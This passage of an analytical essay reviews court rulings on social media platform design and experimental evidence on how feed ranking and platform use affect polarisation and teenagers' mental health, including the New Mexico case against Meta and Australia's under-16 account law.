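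A feed is harder to separate from the posts it shows than a speedometer is. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal suits by families and school districts in Oakland, went through the platforms' alleged defects one by one. She let claims about weak parental controls and hard-to-delete accounts proceed, but held that Section 230 barred others, including claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. The school districts say the platforms forced them to spend money on counselling and discipline. The judge let much of their negligence case go forward in 2024 and chose six districts, including Tucson in Arizona and Breathitt County in Kentucky, as test cases.

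State judges have gone further. A Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, identified as Kaley, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers confined their argument to features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

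New Mexico held its trial in two phases, and in the first a jury considered whether Meta had misled people. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, but the instruction for counting violations was narrower. Jurors were to count the minors who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty was $375 million. The judge kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of this phase to avoid confusing the jurors.

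In the second phase, which had no jury, Biedscheid adopted a comparison that Meta had proposed. In it, the platforms are a factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are its pollution. A court can make the owner clean up the pollution without closing the factory. Biedscheid held that Section 230 didn't apply, because the state challenged the design of the platforms rather than other people's posts.

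The comparison fits night-time notifications well but the feed less well, because a factory's smoke harms people who never buy its product, whereas a feed affects a girl's mood largely through the posts she looks at. The state's own case drew on this link between posts and harm. According to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the prosecutors held Meta responsible for pushing out harmful material through its algorithms. Critics see talk of product design as a way around the Constitution. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) warns that if officials can persuade judges and juries that their real target is product design, "all bets are off".

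This seems to have influenced Biedscheid's choice of remedies. He had ruled that the claim concerned design, not publishing, but he declined to order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll, partly because Section 230 might protect them. He left such industry-wide features to legislators and regulators, and for problematic use he largely adopted measures that Meta had offered. The twice-yearly reports he ordered cover Meta's compliance with each measure, not teenagers' health. He also ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. He cut the period from 15 years to five and reduced the sum again because other companies share the blame.

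The rulings so far don't add up to a rule about any single feature:

| Feature | Allowed a rule or claim | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feeds for minors | Ninth Circuit, 2025 (for the time being) | New Mexico, 2026 |
| Autoplay or endless scrolling | Los Angeles, 2026 (autoplay) | Oakland, 2023 (endless feeds); New Mexico, 2026 (both) |
| Notifications at night | New Mexico, 2026 | Federal district court in California, 2024 |
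| Visible like counts | New Mexico, 2026 | Ninth Circuit, 2025 |

### What the courts accepted as proof of cause

The scientific evidence in New Mexico was about the whole state. Zachary Ward, an expert in health decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils, adjusted for other influences the survey recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He estimated that these children made up 21% of all those with a mental health concern. These figures imply that about half of all the children had a concern, which suggests a broad definition.

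An estimate like Ward's is accurate only if the adjusted difference between heavier and lighter users is causal. If unhappy teenagers scroll more because they are unhappy, the estimate is too high, and a survey taken in a single year can't rule that out. The psychologist Jean Twenge cited other support, including studies that follow teenagers over time and experiments in which people cut back their use. Meta's experts replied that the studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid called their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. That is normal in a civil case, where the state doesn't have to reach scientific certainty, but Lubin and Gilbert want a randomised comparison, which is a stricter test.

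To link the harm to Meta in particular, and not just to social media in general, Biedscheid relied on Twenge's opinion that Meta's platforms were a substantial factor and on school officials who said that Instagram caused most of the trouble they saw. Under New Mexico law, a cause need not be the only one, and a defendant is responsible for the harm it causes even to people who were already vulnerable. He therefore gave little weight to the argument that the state's children already faced poverty and violence.

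### One plaintiff and a population

Kaley's jury instead had to decide whether the company was a substantial factor in her harm. In California, that means it contributed more than trivially, but it need not be the only cause. Jurors could decide this from her history, her doctors and the company's conduct without knowing how the average teenager fares. Their view of the witnesses also mattered, and according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, they didn't find Zuckerberg credible.

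Such a verdict is compatible with almost any effect on the population, because the average user can be unharmed, or even better off, while a minority suffers badly. Kaley was not randomly chosen from the thousands of people who have sued, let alone from everyone who uses Instagram. The finding that the companies were careless generalizes better, since millions of others used the same features.

It is also hard to infer from population figures what caused one person's depression. State figures for 2023 showed that New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. If 100 in every thousand lighter users have symptoms, 136 in every thousand heavy users do. Even if social media caused the whole difference, it would account for 36 of those 136 cases, or about 26%. (Ward also arrived at 26%,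 but for all young people with symptoms, including lighter users, so he must have used a different comparison.) A depressed heavy user who had only this statistic would probably lose, because a civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely than not, and the chance that social media caused her depression would be about one in four. By this arithmetic, the risk would have to more than double before the statistic alone was enough.

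An individual plaintiff can win with other evidence, as Kaley did. But if an effect is moderate and spread over many people, most of the people harmed can't prove it individually, while a state suing for its whole population can. That is a good argument for judging feeds by their effects on groups, and New Mexico's attorney general won on that basis.

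## Does harm come from the ranking or from the posts?

Even if Zachary Ward's estimate for New Mexico is right, it doesn't establish whether a different feed would have spared any of the children he counted. Suppose a girl watches 60 dieting videos in a week. The recommender may have shown them to her when she would have been content with something else. She may have wanted them and looked for them. Or creators may have noticed that dieting videos reach large audiences and made thousands more, so that almost any feed would have been full of them.

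These explanations imply different remedies. If the ranking adds harm, limiting a feed's measured effects addresses the cause. If the demand comes from users, they may respond to a gentler ranking by using search or switching to another app. If producers adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards, changing a few users' feeds will do little because the same posts remain available, but changing everyone's feed could have a considerable effect over time.

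| Explanation | Likely result if a random few get a new ranking | Likely result if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking adds harm | They see less harmful material and do better | The same for all users |
| Users bring the demand | They look elsewhere, or share more of the harmful posts they still see | Little change, or a move to other apps |
| Producers adapt | Little change | Producers make different posts, and harm falls slowly |

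A platform's ranking, its posts and the user's contact with friends there may all contribute to harm at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to change how the platform picks or orders posts while people keep using it. Studies that pay people to quit can't do this, because quitting removes all three together.

### What the ranking adds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in shuffled order. The latest tweets serve as a baseline, because a feed full of angry tweets might only reflect a user's decision to follow angry people.

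The ranking added anger beyond what those decisions explain. The tweets it picked expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 SD. The pattern was similar when a language model labeled the tweets.

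The audit supports the first explanation, at least for what people see and how they feel while reading. It can't show that the feeling lasts, because participants reported it straight after each tweet. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The newest-first list isn't a neutral baseline, since people follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide part of the ranking's influence.

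Ranking can make a feed worse on one measure and better on another. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, randomly selected volunteers on Facebook and Instagram got newest-first feeds, while the rest kept the usual ranking. On Facebook, the newest-first feed cut uvcivil posts by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. This suggests that Facebook's ranking had been reducing the share of posts from such sources.

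That second finding led to a dispute about the experiment's timing. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed, which it called "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the comparison group's feed during the experiment, and that the published study didn't report them. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

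Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, or 59.1 units for every 100. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout, ordinary ranking would have carried about 78 units, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The right correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. By this rough estimate, Facebook's ordinary ranking still showed less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but by a smaller margin than the study implied.

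Few details of the emergency changes are public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One demoted posts in proportion to their predicted likelihood of being hate speech or incitement. Another demoted news publishers with low quality scores. Meta withdrew several of the measures within weeks of the election and brought some back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The researchers who ran the original study stand by their results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News.

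X's ranking in the summer of 2023 had a different effect from Facebook's. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts in users' algorithmic and chronological feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Both companies' rankings were built largely on engagement, but Facebook's reduced the share of unreliable sources and X's reduced the share of news. The effect of algorithmic ranking therefore depends on the company and on when it is measured.

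### Whether a different feed changes people

A feed can become angrier without making its readers angrier a month later. The Meta experiment is the best-known evidence that changing a feed needn't change attitudes. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* is a summary by the New York University centre that helped to lead the project. It reports that the volunteers were heavy users. Those with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average American user, and those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. Switching to the newest-first feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth, but over three months it had no significant effect on how extreme their views were, how much they knew about politics or how they felt about the other party.

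Political scientists call that last measure affective polarisation. They usually ask people to rate each party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then compare the ratings.

Companion experiments changed which posts people saw in other ways. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news people saw but didn't measurably change their attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no effect on eight measures of attitude (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

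The project's most recent result is a problem for people who would rely on content rules. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that, for several months, showed people about 70% less content from pages, groups, sites and accounts that repeatedly published misinformation. Beliefs and attitudes didn't measurably change, even among the people who had seen most of this material beforehand. Since reducing exposure to these sources also had no measurable effect, the failure of newest-first feeds to change attitudes is weak evidence that the posts matter more than the ranking. A misinformation researcher writing in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) called the study rigorous but warned that platforms may use it to exonerate themselves.

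These experiments left several possibilities open. They could reliably detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD or more. In the United States, affective polarisation has risen by about 1.1 SD in 40 years, or a little under 0.03 SD a year. The experiments therefore make it unlikely that a few weeks of altered ranking has more effect than an ordinary year of American politics, but even an effect that size would be large for a few weeks. A smaller effect that built up over a decade could have gone unnoticed. Volunteers may also be unusual. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare experiment accepted. There was also interference, because the participants' friends kept their ranked feeds and continued to share posts from them.

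Two later experiments, which selected posts by their content, did change feelings about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered X's "For You" feed without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension sent each feed to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

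After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others' feeds. Each change lasted seven days, and 1,256 people finished the study in the summer of 2024. People whose hostile posts were moved down rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who got extra ones rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of the national trend. The confidence intervals for both estimates nearly reach zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects are similar in size and opposite in direction.

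When asked in the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less or more anger out of 100, depending on how their feed had been changed. That difference had disappeared by the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The study was too small to rule out a modest commercial cost, and too short to show whether the warmer feelings would last a month.

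Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Between September 2024 and February 2025, they gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about each party, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

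Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how people rated their own party and the other. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, though each change was well under half a minute a day. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Well-being, news knowledge and empathy for opponents didn't detectably change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change what people saw on their phones. Many participants had also stopped answering surveys by the end.

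The fall of 0.027 SD is just below the size that the Meta experiments could reliably detect, so an effect of this size may also have been present on Facebook in 2020. The two results therefore do not necessarily conflict.

### Turning the ranking on and turning it off

Gauthier and colleagues offer another reason for the lack of an effect in 2020. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching in either direction. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed.

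Before the study, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 0.14 SD more engaged and moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 people who already used the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views.

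The likely reason is that people who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow those accounts after the ranking is turned off. The Facebook users who got newest-first feeds in 2020 had also spent years choosing friends, pages and groups on a ranked platform, so the experiment may have come too late to undo much of the ranking's effect.

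The result may instead reflect differences in temperament between people who had chosen the chronological feed and people who accepted the default, since the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. They also had to trust most participants to stay on the assigned feed. X in 2023 may not resemble other platforms, or X today.

A shift to the right in people's political views isn't a harm, and a regulator that treated it as one would be taking sides. The experiment found no effect on affective polarisation or well-being. For people who switched to the algorithm, though, the margin of error on well-being includes a decline of about 0.1 standard deviations, which would matter across millions of users.

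The finding matters for Lubin and Gilbert because it affects which users an experiment should compare. If harm comes mainly from the first months on a ranked feed, an experiment that turns the ranking off for established users will understate it. A company that wanted a reassuring result could run that experiment. A better test would include people who have just joined, before the recommender has shaped whom they follow.

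### What users bring with them

The strongest evidence for user demand comes from India. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment run with a TikTok-like platform of about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million randomly selected users and showed them randomly chosen posts in their language. Another 6 million people kept the usual recommendations. Users didn't know about the change, so the experiment avoids relying on unusual volunteers, a problem in the Meta experiments.

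Kalra analysed the 231,814 of these people who used the app in Hindi and had been active before the change. She used Google software to identify toxic (rude or abusive) posts and checked the results on political posts, where most of the toxic material attacked India's Muslim minority. In the first month, the control group saw 19 toxic posts on average. People with random feeds saw 27% fewer and spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about two and a half hours.

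About half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts. Those with random feeds viewed about 212 posts, compared with 247 in the control group, a drop of 14%. The rest of the fall came from a lower share of toxic posts among those they saw.

Sharing fell less than viewing did. People with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but Kalra estimates that they shared the toxic posts they saw at an 18% higher rate. She concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they partly compensate for being shown fewer toxic posts. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points.

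The averages hide opposite effects on different people:

| Toxic posts in the user's feed before the change | Toxic posts viewed in a month, personalised feed | Random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 38 | about 19 |
| Least | 10 | 13 |

When posts were selected at random, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut their total viewing by 23% and reported spending more time on other apps, perhaps because they were looking for what the feed no longer gave them. People who didn't care for toxic posts saw more of them than they had in a personalised feed, though they didn't share more. A law requiring unpersonalised feeds for everybody might also expose these people to more toxic posts.

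Kalra's results support the demand explanation less than her conclusion suggests. Random feeds halved toxic viewing among the most exposed users, so the recommender had been supplying much of it. People with random feeds searched more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of what users viewed, and Kalra doubts that searching drove the result. The higher rate of sharing may just mean that people forwarded the few posts they saw of the kind they liked.

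Which of her two percentages matters depends on the harm. If a toxic post does damage when people share it to WhatsApp groups, the 20% fall in sharing is the relevant figure. If watching does the damage, as it might for a girl who sees dieting videos, the 27% fall in viewing is more relevant, and still liking such videos doesn't cancel the benefit of seeing fewer.

The assumption that tastes are fixed is also questionable. TipTop's users had formed their tastes partly on TipTop, under a recommender that learned from each thing they watched. If ranking can change whom people follow on X within seven weeks, some of what looks like prior demand in India may be an effect of earlier ranking. Kalra's experiment began with existing users, so it can't separate prior demand from the effects of earlier ranking.

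"Demand" can also mean what people click or what they say they want, and the two differ. Participants in the Twitter audit rated the ranked tweets as only slightly more welcome than the latest ones (0.06 SD), and the ranked political tweets as less welcome (0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. People asked for less hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side, so some of the demand for partisan hostility is real and deliberate.

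### What producers learn to make

Many critics suspect that ranking has its greatest effect on the people who make the posts. In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and shares. According to leaked internal documents, political parties and journalists then felt they had to "skew negative in their communications on Facebook". If so, the ranking changed what everyone could see, including people with newest-first feeds.

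Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, cite those documents and add that the negative share of French political tweets rose from 31% in 2012 to more than 50% in 2022. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so the timing fits, but French politics also changed considerably in those ten years. In their computer simulation, calibrated on French political Twitter, feeds that maximise engagement overexpose users to negative posts. They conclude that "this is not a user behavior problem but a technology problem", but the simulation doesn't establish that. It assumes that users are more likely to stop and read a negative post, and the recommender learns to exploit that habit, so users and technology both contribute to the result.

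The experiments on individual users can't settle this question because they don't measure how creators respond to a ranking. Kalra changed the feeds of only 1% of TipTop's users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. In the Twitter audit, if authors had already learned to write angrily for the ranking, their tweets would also have appeared in the newest-first lists, and the comparison would have understated the ranking's influence. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform which adopted one of their rankings would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, partly because creators would respond, but they have no data on this.

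A proper test would require changing the ranking for a whole market. For example, a platform could change its weights for everyone in ten randomly selected countries, leave them alone in ten similar ones, and compare what creators post after a year. This would also reduce interference, since most of a user's friends would have the same ranking. Only a platform could run such a trial, and none of the studies above had a platform willing to do it. Until a platform runs one, the claim that ranking makes creators post worse content is plausible but has much weaker support than the claim that ranking changes what people see.

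### What would count against the structural view

Lubin and Gilbert claim that structural harm comes from feedback, "not content itself". If this claim is to guide regulation, it should be testable, and four results would weaken it.

We could conclude that ranking adds little harm if a platform replaced engagement ranking across a whole market for a year or more and found that the health of its newest and heaviest users stayed the same within a narrow margin. The 2020 experiments don't meet this standard because they lasted three months, changed the feeds of scattered individuals and measured political outcomes rather than health.

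Content rules would look sufficient if removing a small, recognisable class of posts eliminated most of the harm without changing the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues come closest to showing this. They changed people's feelings by moving posts that software could identify one at a time, which suggests that part of the harm is in the posts. But the typical participant in the first experiment had 22 of these posts moved down each day, and most of them presumably complied with X's rules, so a moderator who deleted only violations would have left them up.

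If users quickly regained their old exposure, that would favour the demand explanation. Kalra found some movement to other apps, but within TipTop the heaviest viewers regained only part of the exposure they had lost.

A fourth test would isolate the feedback loop. Researchers could pair up users, let one user's feed respond to them as usual, and show the other user the same posts in the same order. If both fared equally badly, the mix of posts would explain the harm, and the feed's response to each person would matter only because it produced that mix. Lubin and Gilbert would then have to give up the phrase "not content itself", but could keep the idea of measuring a feed's total effect.

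Current evidence gives the first explanation solid support for exposure and modest support for attitudes among adults. It also supports the second, which probably limits how much any change of ranking can achieve. None of these experiments tested whether a different ranking would leave a 14-year-old less depressed, the question that matters most to the New Mexico court and to Lubin and Gilbert.

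## How large are the effects on mental health?

None of the ranking experiments measured depression in teenagers, so the best evidence on mental health comes from cruder studies that change whether or how much people use a platform. These measure the effect of the whole platform, not just its feed. Hundreds of other studies compare heavy users with light ones, so, as with Zachary Ward's estimate for New Mexico, the unhappiness may have come before the heavy use.

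### Paying adults to quit

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with that of users who kept their accounts. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people reported spending some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. They also knew less about the news.

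*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial that two of the same economists helped run before the 2020 election, as part of the project with Meta that also tested newest-first feeds. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Everyone therefore knew the study was about quitting, and the two groups differed by five weeks of use. Afterwards the researchers asked participants how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into one index.

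| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished the study | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Fall in daily time on the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes | no clear fall |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Group that seemed to gain most | people aged 35 and over | women aged 18 to 24 |

These effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average improvement across the six results was equivalent to 3.8 people in every hundred answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, and five weeks without Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

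The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is less certain, because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, mostly political, and some would look significant by chance. If quitting Instagram had no effect, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the other tests, the result missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

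Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD. This fits the common worry about Instagram and body image, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the differences among the four age and sex groups were not quite significant. The result is weak evidence about younger girls, but it is a good reason to run a trial on them.

Lubin argues that the worst harms fall on the heaviest users. The trial found no significant difference between people who used the platforms more than the median and those who used them less. This is only weak evidence against Lubin's claim, because the half of the sample above the median is a much broader group than the top 1% of users.

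People who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, many of which, including TikTok and YouTube, have feeds of their own. People who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of their saved time on other apps. If every feed harmed people equally, someone who swapped one for another would feel no better, and the trial would show no effect. The Instagram figure therefore measures how much worse Instagram is than its substitutes, and it is little evidence of whether feeds in general do harm. More time offline can't explain the figure, because people who quit Instagram didn't spend any more time offline.

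Other features of the trial could bias the estimate in either direction. Five weeks may be too short for a slow harm to fade. Participants knew they had quit Facebook, and those who expected a break to do them good may have reported that it did. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the study, all of them adults, and those willing to quit for $25 a week may have been getting little from the platform.

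### What the other trials add up to

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, including their own from 2018. The estimated effects ranged from 0.02 SD, in a study of 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a study of 140. Studies that small can easily produce a large effect by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish those that do. The average across the seven trials, with more weight given to the more precise ones, is 0.11 SD, nearly twice the new Facebook figure.

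Reviewers disagree about whether to pool short trials with long ones. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average benefit from cutting back of about 0.09 SD, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In 2025 Johannes Thrul and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments by length. People who cut back felt worse by about 0.17 SD in trials shorter than a week, and better by about the same amount in trials that lasted a week or more.

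One explanation is withdrawal. A heavy user who stops for a day may be restless and miss her friends, so a one-day trial could make quitting look harmful even if a month off would do her good. Splitting the trials by length is sensible, but Thrul and colleagues did it after the results were known, which makes a pattern easier to find.

The most striking recent figures come from a study with a weaker design. Calvert and colleagues reported in 2025 that young American adults had about 25% fewer symptoms of depression and 16% fewer of anxiety after a week off social media. The participants chose to take the break, and the study had no randomised comparison group. People often volunteer for a break like this when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a week later anyway. The lack of a control group helps explain why the effect was larger than in the 2020 trial.

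### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Studies of individuals who quit social media can miss the effects of a whole community using it, because each person who quits still lives among people who haven't. Facebook's early history helps researchers study those wider effects, because the site opened to one group of colleges after another from 2004, and a large part of each campus usually joined at about the same time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the dates Facebook reached each college with surveys in which students across the country described their mental health.

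The researchers compare how depression rates change at different colleges. Suppose the share of depressed students rises from 20% to 24% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at one still waiting for it. The second college shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the researchers attribute the other two percentage points to Facebook. This works if the colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Facebook didn't reach colleges in random order, since it began with selective universities, but differences between colleges that stay constant over time don't bias the estimate. The estimate would be too high if something else worsened students' moods at each college just as Facebook got there.

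Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD after Facebook arrived, an effect about 40% larger than the improvement in emotional state from quitting it in 2020. Todesco (2022) reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, a news article for Bocconi University, where Braghieri works. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The researchers think the most likely cause is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers.

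In 2004 and 2005 Facebook had no news feed, so students visited each other's profiles and no recommender chose what they saw. The study is evidence that a social network can lower a population's mood without ranking anything, and better ranking might not remove that harm. Comparing whole populations revealed the harm, which reviewing individual posts would have missed because a cheerful photo breaks no rule. This supports Lubin and Gilbert's method but weakens their claim that feedback between users and ranking causes the harm.

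The result is hard to apply to a 14-year-old today, because the students were mostly over 18 and Facebook had less than a hundredth of its present users. The feed added since then could have made things worse, or it could have made them better, for instance by showing people more strangers' jokes and fewer classmates' parties.

### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025 Australia began to require ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) did much to bring about such laws, predicted that children would get "countless hours of their childhoods back", according to Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian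 Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

The first official results are in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law and three months after it took effect. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change.

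Social media could still affect children's mental health despite this result. About one child in ten lost an account. If each of them gained 0.11 SD, as much as the young women who quit Instagram, the average for all children would rise by only about 0.011 SD. The smallest change the survey reported as significant was 0.09 SD, about eight times as large. For the survey to detect a gain of 0.11 SD per affected child, the law would have had to work far better or the survey would have had to be far larger.

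Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used a sharper comparison but far fewer people. They followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should differ little except in whether the law applies to them. They estimated that daily use fell by five percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, which excludes almost nothing. The study was designed to detect a fall of 45 points, and only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to count in the estimate. The main analysis did not measure mental health.

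The ban seems to have failed in large part because teenagers didn't want to leave social media while their friends stayed on it. In a spring 2026 survey summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying, and those who complied reported more boredom and more difficulty keeping up with friends. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that teenagers wanted two in three of their peers to stay off before they would do so themselves.

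The Australian law may eventually provide evidence about the effects of feeds in particular, because it has changed the feed for some children who still watch YouTube. The share of children with a YouTube account fell from 33.2% to 23.3%, but the survey found no significant fall in the share who watched YouTube. Some children evidently kept watching while logged out or on somebody else's account. Geraghty and Goldstein point out that YouTube can't personalise the feed of a child who has no account, though Google might still be able to do so through the browser.

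The eSafety Commissioner plans to use larger samples to compare children who kept their accounts with children who lost them. The two groups will differ in other ways, because a child who works to keep an account probably cares more about it. Further surveys at 12 and 24 months should at least show whether stronger enforcement reduces use.

### Why Haidt and Twenge think the harm is large

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge start with the timing of the rise in depression among girls. In 2010, about 12% of American girls aged 12 to 17 had had a major depressive episode in the past year, and by 2021 the figure was about 29%. The rise began as Instagram and smartphones with front-facing cameras became common. Depression rose similarly among girls in several other English-speaking countries in the same decade. Hospital admissions of girls for self-harm also increased there, which makes it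 harder to argue that girls had simply become more willing to talk about their feelings.

Haidt and Twenge's most important argument is that social media changed childhood for everyone at once by moving friendship onto phones. A girl who quits alone benefits little, since her friends are still on their phones and she has lost touch with them. A trial that takes individuals off a platform would then understate the gain from taking everybody off, and might even find a loss. The Australian teenagers who complied and felt left out fit this account well, as does the college study, in which a whole campus changed together and the effect was larger than in the 2020 trial.

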